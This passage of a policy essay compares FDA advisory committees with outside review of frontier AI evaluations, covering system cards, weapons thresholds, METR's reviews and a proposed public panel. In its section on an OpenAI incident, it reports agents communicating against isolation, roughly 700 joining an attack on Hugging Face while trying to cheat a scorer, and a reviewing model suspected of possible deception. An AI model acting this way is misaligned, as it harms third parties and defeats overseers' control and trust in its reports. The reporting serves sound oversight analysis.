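That makes at least six sessions on five occasions, four of them about a company's application. Daval and colleagues, who left out the vaccine committee, would probably count three. Jefferies appears to count each application separately, so its count of seven for 2025 is best compared with four. Unless the FDA held other meetings that drew little coverage, the number is still below the previous year's, despite the restart.

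The July session on peptides shows that officials can use their discretion to call a meeting as well as to avoid one. Fidler described the result as a victory for the health agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The votes were close, so nobody could have been sure of the result beforehand, but a minister or agency head who wants expert support for a policy can choose when to ask for it.

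### Are meetings worth the trouble?

Tidmarsh considered a meeting on each drug redundant. He said it took "a tremendous amount of work" from companies and the agency, and that the FDA would rather spend the time on "the big questions". In March 2026, an unnamed senior official went further while defending the FDA's demand that a gene therapy for Huntington's disease undergo another trial, in which some patients would have sham surgery. He told reporters that committee meetings were costly and slow, and often relied on "oomph and flash instead of scientific truth". According to Fierce Biotech, he also complained that companies curated the public speakers and that some committee members did not read the papers.

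The complaint that committee meetings create a lot of work is fair. A company may spend 33 business days on its briefing document alone, and FDA staff have to write their own, redact both and prepare presentations while they are still reviewing the application. Not all of this work is extra, because reviewers have to assess the trials whether or not a committee meets. The joint briefing document for cancer drugs removes part of the duplication. A published estimate of what a meeting costs the agency would help, since the benefits are hard to put in money and the argument about costs has mostly lacked figures.

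The record up to 2021 is discouraging for the promise to concentrate on big questions. The FDA cut meetings without a regulatory vote, where such questions are usually discussed, from 14 to one, a sharper cut than it made to votes on new drugs.

A committee meeting need not delay a decision, because the FDA works to a target date for each application and the committee can meet before it. The target date for deramiocel was 22 August, 24 days after the committee voted. The review ran past that date because Capricor wanted to add longer-term data and change the proposed use. Meetings do carry some risk of delay. Bad weather, for example, postponed the eteplirsen meeting from January to April 2016. A meeting would also be harder to fit in if the agency were trying to decide faster than usual. Paul Romness, who runs the drug company OS Therapies, told McKenzie's outlet that the FDA's push for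 continuous, real-time review favours internal experts, who may reach an answer before anyone could organise a public hearing.

The FDA follows committee votes 88% of the time, which seems to support the charge of redundancy, since the agency could perhaps have reached most of those decisions alone. But it does not know in advance which votes will go against its staff, and committees opposed 30% of the new drugs put to them between 2010 and 2021. Robert Califf, who twice led the FDA, found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow" and said that officials benefit from hearing other experts before they decide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. The public can also learn a great deal from a meeting that is redundant for the reviewers, as it did with deramiocel. For that reason Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, rejects the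 idea that publishing complete response letters makes committees unnecessary.

The official was right about the speakers. Most support approval, and many have financial ties. But the open public hearing took 30 minutes of the morning meeting on camizestrant, and the speakers had no vote. At the eteplirsen meeting, the committee narrowly voted against the drug despite the crowd of speakers. If the problem is who pays for speakers to travel, the FDA could reserve some places for people without a sponsor's support instead of cancelling the whole meeting, which also prevents unpaid speakers like the pharmacist from being heard.

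His complaint about unprepared members is harder to check because it is an impression, and a few bad questions are easy to remember. The two documents on Moderna's flu vaccine came to more than 180 pages, so some members of any panel will surely skim. But the FDA chooses the members, writes half the reading and decides how long they have to read it. The cancer committee lacked the right specialists in May 2025 because of the government's own hiring freeze. He also objects that members have financial conflicts for which the agency has granted many waivers, but the FDA can stop granting them, and it issued none for the camizestrant meeting.

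Defenders of the committees focus more on what happens after a decision. Steven Grossman, who heads a regulatory consulting firm, told McKenzie's outlet that people who think the FDA got an approval wrong can often go back to the transcript. He called the past year's "emphasis on fiat decision-making" unwelcome. Romness said that meetings give the agency a "social license" for controversial decisions. Both men work with or for companies that the FDA regulates, which like to be able to predict what it will do. A sponsor facing rejection may also see a committee as its last chance. But Public Citizen, which usually wants the FDA to be tougher on those companies, also wants more meetings.

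A committee would have little to add if a large trial has a clear result and the FDA staff and the sponsor agree about it. The case for a meeting is much stronger when the two sides disagree about whether a trial succeeded, when reviewers are divided, or when approval would rest on a surrogate endpoint that nobody has used before. However, outsiders usually cannot tell which applications raise these issues unless there is a meeting.

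Daval's group proposed that the FDA publish its criteria for referring a drug to a committee, so that people could compare each decision with them. Researchers argued in RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* that committees cannot support public trust if the agency uses them inconsistently. Carome, writing for Public Citizen, wanted Congress to limit the FDA's discretion and order it to convene committees far more often. Such a requirement would probably waste some meetings on easy cases. Publishing criteria would take little effort, and the criteria would work better if the FDA gave its reasons for skipping a committee at the time it accepted an application, when people could still object.

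### The expert panels of 2025

In the summer of 2025, the FDA tried a quicker format and held two "expert panels". One was on taking the common antidepressants called SSRIs during pregnancy, and the other was on hormone therapy for menopause. Both concerned how to describe the risks of drugs that millions of people already took.

According to *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2025), Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, handpicked the 12 experts on hormone therapy. They recommended removing the drugs' boxed warnings, and in November health officials announced that they would do so. Zuckerman, a former congressional investigator who runs a health research group, noted that the FDA had historically convened an advisory committee before such a change. Makary responded that traditional committees were "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very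 expensive".

Critics called both panels one-sided. Zuckerman told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion". In her article, she criticised the panels for lacking a robust review of the evidence. BioSpace's account mentions no briefing package or vote.

It is unclear whether FACA applied. The Act covers groups that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice or recommendations, but the government's rules for applying it exempt meetings where officials only collect attendees' individual opinions. A recommendation from twelve people for a specific label change sounds like group advice, but if each spoke only for himself or herself, the FDA could argue that the exemption applied. Under the exemption, the Act would not have required the agency to take public comments or release the panel's papers.

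The panels kept the outside experts but dropped much of the rest of the ordinary procedure, so comparing the two helps show which parts of that procedure matter most. The obvious difference is that Makary chose his experts for one subject, whereas standing committee members may face questions that nobody had thought of when they joined. The FDA also picks temporary committee members for a single meeting, which narrows the difference, but on camizestrant they served alongside standing members who disagreed with them.

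A written review from FDA staff probably matters more than who sits on the committee. Even a committee full of supporters would have to address a document that listed the failed endpoints and unexplained deaths, and outsiders could read the same document and judge how well the members had done so. The FDA's main assessment of aducanumab was favourable, but the briefing package also included the statistician's dissent. At an expert panel without such a document, the audience hears only what the invited experts choose to mention, and anyone who suspects they have left out an important study has to find it themselves.

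A precise question and a recorded vote only stop officials from describing a mixed discussion as agreement. A vote would add very little on a panel whose members already agree.

The decision on hormone therapy may still have been correct. A lopsided panel can give good advice, and critics objected mainly to how the FDA had obtained it. The new format was also not obviously much faster. Officials announced the label change several months after the panel met, while the median time from a favourable committee vote to a drug's approval was 74 days. The comparison is rough, because changing labels across a whole group of drugs takes longer than approving one, but it suggests that the meeting itself seldom accounts for most of the time.

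### The recruitment drive

On 30 September 2026, the FDA announced a nationwide effort to recruit committee members in fields from cancer and heart disease to genetics and medical devices. FDA (2026) called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process. A year earlier, the head of its drug center had said he did not think meetings on individual drugs were needed.

The agency published two notices the next day. In one, it invited scientists and other professionals to apply for voting seats on any committee with a current or expected vacancy, and said it would give first consideration to nominations received by 30 November. In the other, it sought consumer representatives, with a deadline of 16 November for the vacancies listed, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). The law firm leaves open whether filling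 the seats will affect how often the FDA uses its committees.

Appointing more members would make it easier to reach a quorum and might reduce the FDA's dependence on temporary members. But the agency could fill every vacancy and still not convene the committees, because the law lets it explain in a letter why it didn't.

The people who will make that choice have also changed. Makary resigned earlier in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, the acting head who launched the drive, was leaving the agency by 1 December. Sara Brenner was to replace him, again in an acting role, after the White House withdrew a nominee for the permanent post, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

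## Who checks frontier AI evaluations now, and what the public sees

AI companies also publish a written case for their products, but often without an accompanying document from a critic. Before releasing one of its most capable models, a developer runs frontier AI evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. No US agency approves AI models the way the FDA approves drugs, so the company that built the model also judges whether it is safe enough to sell.

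### The judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer publishes its evaluation results and safety judgements. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website with shorter summaries. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

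Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its tests, the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

This judgement affects what customers can do with the model. Anthropic runs automated filters on its CB-1 models to block requests for help with weapons. It uses a broader set on Opus 5.5 that also restricts some biology research that has both good and harmful uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, is also above CB-1 and below CB-2, but it has only the narrower filters because Anthropic estimates that its abilities in this area are well below those of Opus 5.5.

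A test score alone cannot show whether a model has reached CB-2. On part of one test, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Mythos 5.1. But it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions and to carry out longer, open-ended research tasks, so Anthropic still ranked it well below Mythos 5.1. FDA staff take similar judgements to an advisory committee.

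Anthropic had also rewritten the CB-2 threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give such people significant help, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. It would probably have been much harder to place Opus 5.5 below CB-2 under the old wording.

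The new wording may be an improvement, since many good research tools could significantly help an expert. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its model had crossed it. A drug company, by contrast, cannot redefine "substantial evidence" before the FDA reviews its trials, because Congress wrote that standard into law.

Outsiders can check some of this reasoning once the system card is public. MCNAIR, a group that posted its work on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. The reviewers pointed out that Anthropic relied on evaluations that take a lot of human labour, and they knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026. They were in much the same position as someone reading a public briefing package, except that Anthropic had already made its decision and there was no regulator's assessment alongside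 the company's.

### Five questions about outside review

Some reviewers see more than the public does. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, appears most often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release, and the European Commission has a scientific panel of independent experts. The table examines their work using questions a reader might ask about an FDA committee.

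| Review | Who chooses the reviewer? | What does the reviewer see? | What is published, and when? | Public deliberation? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | The model, for 10 business days | A summary, on release day | No | No legal duty |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Unpublished material and answers to questions | Full reviews, after release | No | No legal duty, but Anthropic planned revisions |
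| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with both | About 1,300 records of agents' work, and staff | A redacted report, six weeks after the attack | No | No legal duty |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, but developers agree to give access | The model before release | Some results, at times after release | No | No legal duty |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Information that the Commission can demand from developers | Members' declared interests; no timetable tied to releases | No public meeting required | The Commission may act, but need not |

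### What METR could see and publish

Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it through the interface that software developers use. METR gave the model five tasks to judge whether using it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

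METR did not examine the judgement about weapons, and wrote that it had not set out to verify Anthropic's compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic says in its executive summary that external testing of the model's research abilities was consistent with its own conclusion. This is fair, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had certified the threshold judgements as a whole. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names a second outside tester, Frontier Design.

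OpenAI gave METR other kinds of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, as METR (2026) discloses at the top of its post.

A sponsor has no such power over the FDA's document. METR has some protection because it can refuse to sign off on a text it disagrees with. But an AI company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer back, while a drug company can't choose a different regulator.

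METR usually sees more when it reviews a risk report, which presents Anthropic's case for how much danger its models pose. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic had removed passages that might help someone misuse a model or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public.

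METR also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it saw five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access resembles that of FDA committee members, who receive the complete version of a briefing document, except that Anthropic itself decides what to withhold from the public and asks METR for comments.

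Outside review of a risk report isn't automatic, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand one. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when The Next Web covered it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does contain a review by Claude, but Claude is the company's own AI model and so is not an independent reviewer. Its review may be better informed because Claude had read about an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

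### What the public learned from METR about Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing survey response as a negative one.

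METR also thought the survey sample was too small, so a single response may matter more than it seems to. It objected that the questions allowed only coarse answers, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it automated research completely.

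METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. Reporting only that METR agreed would have left out most of what was useful in its review, just as the vote count left out much of what members thought about camizestrant.

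A careful outsider could have criticised the survey's design from the published report. The missing response would have been much harder to find without the additional material Anthropic shared with METR, so the public probably would not otherwise have learned of it. FDA reviewers can catch such errors because they have the sponsor's data.

Anthropic prepared changes after receiving the criticism, and METR reviewed those too. METR published both reviews and recommended that people read the original, which covered the report as Anthropic first wrote it. This is good practice because a reader who saw only the corrected report would not know what was wrong with the first version. But the reviews came out on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, whereas the corrections to the camizestrant briefing document came while the FDA was still deciding.

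### Six days inside OpenAI

METR took part in a more intrusive review after an OpenAI hacking exercise went wrong in July 2026. AI agents, which are models that act on a computer with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have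 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators read records with the agents' raw reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The first sets of records covered about 285 agents, and the last one covered 1,196. They expanded and revised the report significantly because of the return visits, so a company could badly limit a review just by keeping it short.

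OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could examine. It chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would be enough. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need access to every model involved and the ability to search training data for similar behaviour.

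OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is more useful than the page count that the FDA suggests for redacted documents, if readers trust the investigators.

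Readers have reasons for both trust and caution. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They needed the models because nobody could read so many long records in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, but it also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and judged the agents too charitably, and they wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception. The FDA's principle is that committee members should not review their own work, but the investigators had no practical way to follow a similar rule.

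They were also unusually frank about their relationship with OpenAI. While negotiating edits and redactions, they considered that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. FDA committee members, by contrast, do not need a sponsor's invitation to do their job.

OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on this investigation, so it is harder than with Opus 4.6 to tell what the public learned only from outsiders.

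### Government reviewers and promised auditors

The UK AI Security Institute exists independently of AI companies, but it generally needs their agreement to test a model before release. Its findings may also be published after the model's release. In November 2024, the institute and its US counterpart published a joint report on their tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model came out.

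In June 2026, President Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days to review powerful AI models before release, according to the trade site PPC Land. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. Government staff can improve a decision by reviewing it without disclosing anything to the public, as happens when the FDA reviews a drug without convening an advisory committee.

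Of the arrangements in the table, the EU's panel has the most formal rules for choosing members. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission selects experts who are independent of AI developers, and the public can read their declarations of interests. The panel can alert the Commission if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then choose to demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. The panel is advisory, like an FDA committee, but it can raise a problem without being asked.

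Companies have also promised to give outside reviewers longer access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, too soon to show whether the promise had changed anything.

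An embedded evaluator might notice a problem during training and ask staff about it before they settle on an explanation. The investigation at OpenAI suggests that extra time inside a company is valuable. But the public would benefit much less if the company could stop the evaluator from publishing or choose what the evaluator examined.

Other plans rely on auditors. At the White House on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that includes an external auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. A legal requirement is harder for a company to abandon than a promise, while a registry mainly helps people find and compare auditors. Neither guarantees that the public will see the evidence behind an audit.

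An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy could confirm that Opus 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold without asking whether Anthropic should have rewritten that threshold. Members of an FDA committee can at least object in public when they think the agency has asked the wrong question.

### Which parts of the FDA procedure have a counterpart

| Part of the FDA procedure | Nearest counterpart in the reviews of AI models |
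|---|---|
| Sponsor's briefing document | System cards and risk reports |
| FDA staff's assessment | METR's reviews and some UK government results, on selected subjects |
| Complete version for outside experts | Unredacted reports that Anthropic gave METR |
| Redaction under public rules | None in METR's reviews; the company decides, sometimes after discussion |
| Screening for conflicts of interest | The EU panel's rules; METR's policy of not taking payment for assessments |
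| Publication before the decision | None |
| Open public hearing | None |
| Public discussion and recorded vote | None |
| Official answer to the advice | Partial: companies may revise a report, and the Commission may act on an alert |

Frontier AI evaluation most resembles the FDA advisory committee process in the parts a company can provide alone or by inviting one trusted organisation. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports cover a wide range of evidence, and METR's criticism of the February report was as direct as much of what FDA staff write about a sponsor's trial. Frontier AI evaluation lacks the parts that would give people without an invitation a role before the decision.

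Critics say the public has too little time to review FDA briefing documents before a meeting, but it had even less time with Opus 5.5. Anthropic published its system card, METR published its summary, and customers got the model on the same day. Anyone who found a mistake in the CB-2 judgement that day could ask Anthropic to correct the document or tighten the filters, but could not influence the release decision.

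## Whether a public expert panel could review frontier AI evaluations

A public panel would let outsiders question a developer's safety judgement before it releases a model. Writers on AI policy have mostly discussed a bigger change, in which a company would need government approval to sell a frontier model. A panel and an approval requirement can exist separately. The FDA now approves most new drugs without convening a panel, and a panel could debate the evidence on an AI model even if no agency had the power to block it.

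### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence for deploying a frontier model widely, and perhaps for developing one. They compared this with licensing in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing. The page also quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who object to licensing and to an "FDA for algorithms".

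In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubted that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define because a model can change and other companies build on it, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. The paper mainly covers the power to approve models, not how an agency should take outside advice.

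*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval process modelled mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. A company would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. In the report's summary, the regulator and the company carry out every step without an outside panel. But a panel could usefully discuss how to write a complete list of requirements and how to design experiments that reliably test them, both of which the summary names as difficulties.

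The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats the agency as a source of lessons rather than a plan to follow. For example, the institute argues that drug companies obey the FDA because they cannot sell their products otherwise, while large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, argues more directly for a new agency and compares today's frontier AI with the snake oil trade before federal drug laws.

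In 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House's executive order on frontier AI might have created a de facto "FDA for AI". It wrote that officials had evaluated models, kept them off the market and let them return, and that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or would make them safe enough. A public panel would address the complaint about unclear standards, because members cannot vote on a standard unless someone has written it down, though it would not satisfy people who oppose vetting altogether.

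### The FDA's own panel on generative AI

The FDA has already put questions about AI to a public committee, its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The committee has nine core voting members, including the chair, and the FDA can add temporary members to suit the topic. The committee's web page lists two meetings, both on generative AI.

| | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medical devices that use generative AI | Devices that use generative AI for mental health |
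| Product under review | None | A hypothetical therapy chatbot |
| Background document | Written by the FDA | Written by the FDA, 27 pages |
| Sponsor's briefing document | None listed | None listed |
| Conflict-of-interest waivers | None | None |
| Recorded vote | None | None |

The meeting materials listed in FDA's *November 20-21, 2024* (2024) and *November 6, 2025* (2025) include slides from companies and academics, but no company's case for a particular product. The committee is therefore an example of a panel giving public advice on AI evidence, but it has not yet judged a sponsor's evaluations.

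At the first meeting, the FDA (2024) asked what it needed to know about a device built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies adapt. It warned that the foundation model would change over time and that little might be known about its training data. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), committee members wanted to see the model's known ways of failing, any limits on its inputs and outputs, how often it made things up, and whether it gave consistent answers to the same input.

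The members recognised that a device company might be unable to supply this because someone else owned the foundation model. They advised the company to provide what it could and to monitor the device more closely after release. That is sensible advice for a device maker, but the committee was still far from reviewing the kind of evidence in a system card. The company that had trained the model was not the sponsor, so the FDA had no application through which to demand its test results.

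According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), FDA scientist Aldo Badano also described the available test methods. A benchmark, a standard set of questions, allows large comparisons, but a developer can fit its model too closely to the questions. Expert graders can judge clinical relevance, but they are expensive and subjective. Another AI model can do the grading, but someone has to check its grading. Frontier developers face the same choices when they test for dangerous abilities.

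The second meeting was more concrete. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reported to members that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. The FDA then described an imaginary chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with major depression. In later questions, it dropped the prescription requirement, then the doctor's diagnosis, and finally the age limit.

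Members saw some promise in the prescription version, especially where therapists are scarce, but became more worried with each change. They wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). According to Craven's *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (2025), John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, wanted regulators to assume the worst of each chatbot until evidence showed that it did not cause those harms. He also asked what researchers should compare a chatbot with, since a patient might otherwise take medication, go for a walk or talk to a chatbot about something else.

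Because the committee did not vote, the FDA had to summarise what the members thought, and its summary was milder than the discussion. When the committee reached the question about children, its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The FDA wrote that members acknowledged the need for better access to care, saw special considerations for children and wanted large trials. This is accurate, but a reader would not guess from it that the panel had hardly known what to say. Bhatt's remark appears in the transcript and in Craven's article.

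Members of the public gave sixteen presentations, some of which raised problems that would also arise with frontier models. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), two speakers from MIT asked the agency to require companies to provide an interface through which independent researchers could test a model and simulate crises. Two other academics presented evidence that people already use general-purpose models for therapy and sometimes receive dangerous answers. But the committee could make little use of that evidence, because Bhatt had explained at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available AI platforms.

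The advice had some effect. Members stressed in 2024 that companies should check AI devices in real use, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the devices' performance after release. The agency also reprinted the 2024 recommendations in the briefing document for the next meeting. This kind of slow, modest influence suits general questions better than a decision about one model.

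### An illustration: is the model below the threshold?

The company, results and vote in the following illustrative design are invented. Company C has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, worded like Anthropic's CB-2. A model crosses the threshold if it can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise. The company believes its new model does not cross the threshold, and a government office asks a panel whether the evidence shows this.

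The panel has 11 voting members: four biologists or chemists who have worked on defence against weapons, three specialists in testing AI models, two statisticians, one expert in information security and one public representative. All 11 have security clearances. A representative of AI developers joins the discussion but does not vote. Members receive one document from the company and one from an independent evaluator, who fills the role that FDA staff have in drug reviews.

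| Subject | Company's document | Evaluator's document |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Exact wording, and any changes in the past two years | Whether the old wording would give a different answer |
| Model | Version tested, its tools, and which safeguards were off | Whether the company will release the same version |
| Tests | Every planned test, its pass mark and its result | Selected tests repeated, and important tests left out |
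| Trials with people | Numbers, outline of the tasks and results | Reanalysis of the full data |
| Weaknesses | Where the model falls short of an expert | Whether better instructions or tools would fix them |
| Updates | Changes that the company thinks need no new review | Changes that should reopen the question |
| Dissent | Staff who disagreed, identified by role | Evaluators who disagreed, and why |

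Suppose the main evidence is a trial in which 40 teams attempt harmless tasks that need the same skills as weapons work. Twenty teams include a human specialist, and the other 20 use the model instead. Twelve of the teams with a specialist succeed (60%), compared with eight of those with the model (40%).

The company writes that the model did worse than the specialist and so cannot replace one. The evaluator replies that 20 teams in each group are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the specialist's advantage runs from about −10 to 50 percentage points, so the model might be slightly better than the specialist or far worse. The company would need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point difference.

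Both statements are correct, and publishing them does not help anyone make a weapon. A reader told only that the model "underperformed human experts" would not know how weak the evidence was.

Members then vote on two questions:

- Has the company shown that this version of the model, with its safeguards off, is below the threshold as written?
- Is the threshold as written a suitable point at which to require stronger safeguards?

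The first question puts the burden of proof on the company, as the FDA did with AstraZeneca. The second lets a member object to the threshold without misstating the evidence. Members also discuss, without voting, what further result would change their minds.

The panel members vote simultaneously and explain their votes in public. Suppose they split 4 to 7 on the first question and 8 to 3 on the second. Seven members would then think the company had not proved its case, but they might not think the model can replace a weapons scientist. Before the meeting, the company has promised that after a "no" on the first question, it will either apply its stronger safeguards or publish its reasons for refusing. The company could still release the model after a "no".

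### What the public would see

The FDA's 2008 lists of releasable and exempt information are a useful starting point for redacting the two documents.

| Item in the 2008 lists | FDA treatment | Nearest item for an AI model | Treatment in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of safety and effectiveness data | Release | Aggregate scores, with sample sizes and confidence intervals | Release |
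| Protocols | Release | Who took part, for how long, with what tools and pass marks | Release, without the dangerous details of tasks |
| Statistical protocols and analyses | Release | Statistical methods and reanalyses | Release |
| Written discussion of the data | Release | Reviewers' criticisms and disagreements | Release |
| Raw data | Withhold | Full transcripts of the model's answers | Withhold |
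| Manufacturing processes | Withhold | Model weights (the numbers that training produces), training methods and other internals | Withhold |
| Personal information | Withhold | Names of test participants | Withhold |
| No counterpart | None | Hazardous questions, answers and methods of defeating safeguards | Withhold |

Copying the lists word for word would cause a problem because they exempt product failure rates from release. For an AI model, the share of dangerous requests that get past the filters may be the most important safety figure, so the panel would need to publish it. The company could still keep secret which requests got through.

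The public version would also need to distinguish passages withheld for commercial secrecy from those withheld as information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. A company might be tempted to describe an embarrassing result as hazardous. If each redaction were labeled with its reason and page count, and the evaluator confirmed the reason, readers could at least see how often the company relied on each one.

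### Objections to the design

The table groups the main objections by how they would affect such a panel and by whether they also apply to existing reviews by companies and invited evaluators.

| Objection | Effect on a public panel | Existing reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Key evidence is hazardous | Defeats a fully open panel, but not one with closed sessions | Same problem, with the company choosing what to withhold |
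| Review is too slow | Defeats the FDA's timetable for every release, but not a shorter one for selected models | Less delay, but often too little time |
| Few experts lack ties | Changes the membership | Applies at least equally |
| Standards are unsettled | Changes the questions | Applies equally |
| Models change after the vote | Limits what the vote covers | Applies equally |
| No agency has to decide | Defeats an FDA-style role, but not a voluntary advisory one | Applies equally |

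#### Hazardous evidence

In the illustration, most of the argument concerns statistics and test design, which the panel can discuss openly. But the argument may depend on a particular answer the model gave. One biologist may think the model has solved a hard step in making a weapon, while another thinks its solution would fail in a laboratory. They cannot settle this in public without describing the step.

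An AI panel could close part of a meeting to discuss dangerous material, as the FDA can for trade secrets, but it would need a legal basis. FOIA exempts classified information but has no general exemption for information that is merely dangerous. The government might have to classify the material, or Congress might have to pass a law to protect it.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced a similar problem in 2011, when it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The researchers had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December, the board recommended publishing the conclusions but not the details that would let others repeat the work.

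The board considered revised papers and new information in a closed meeting in March 2012. It voted unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 for publication of the other. Both had appeared by the end of June. Officials had not found a practical way to share the withheld details only with the scientists who needed them, which weakened the case for redacted versions.

The review shows that a panel can examine hazardous material in private and still publish a vote and its reasons. It also shows that closed meetings make the process harder for the public to check. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. Outsiders could hardly judge whether he was right, because there was no public session.

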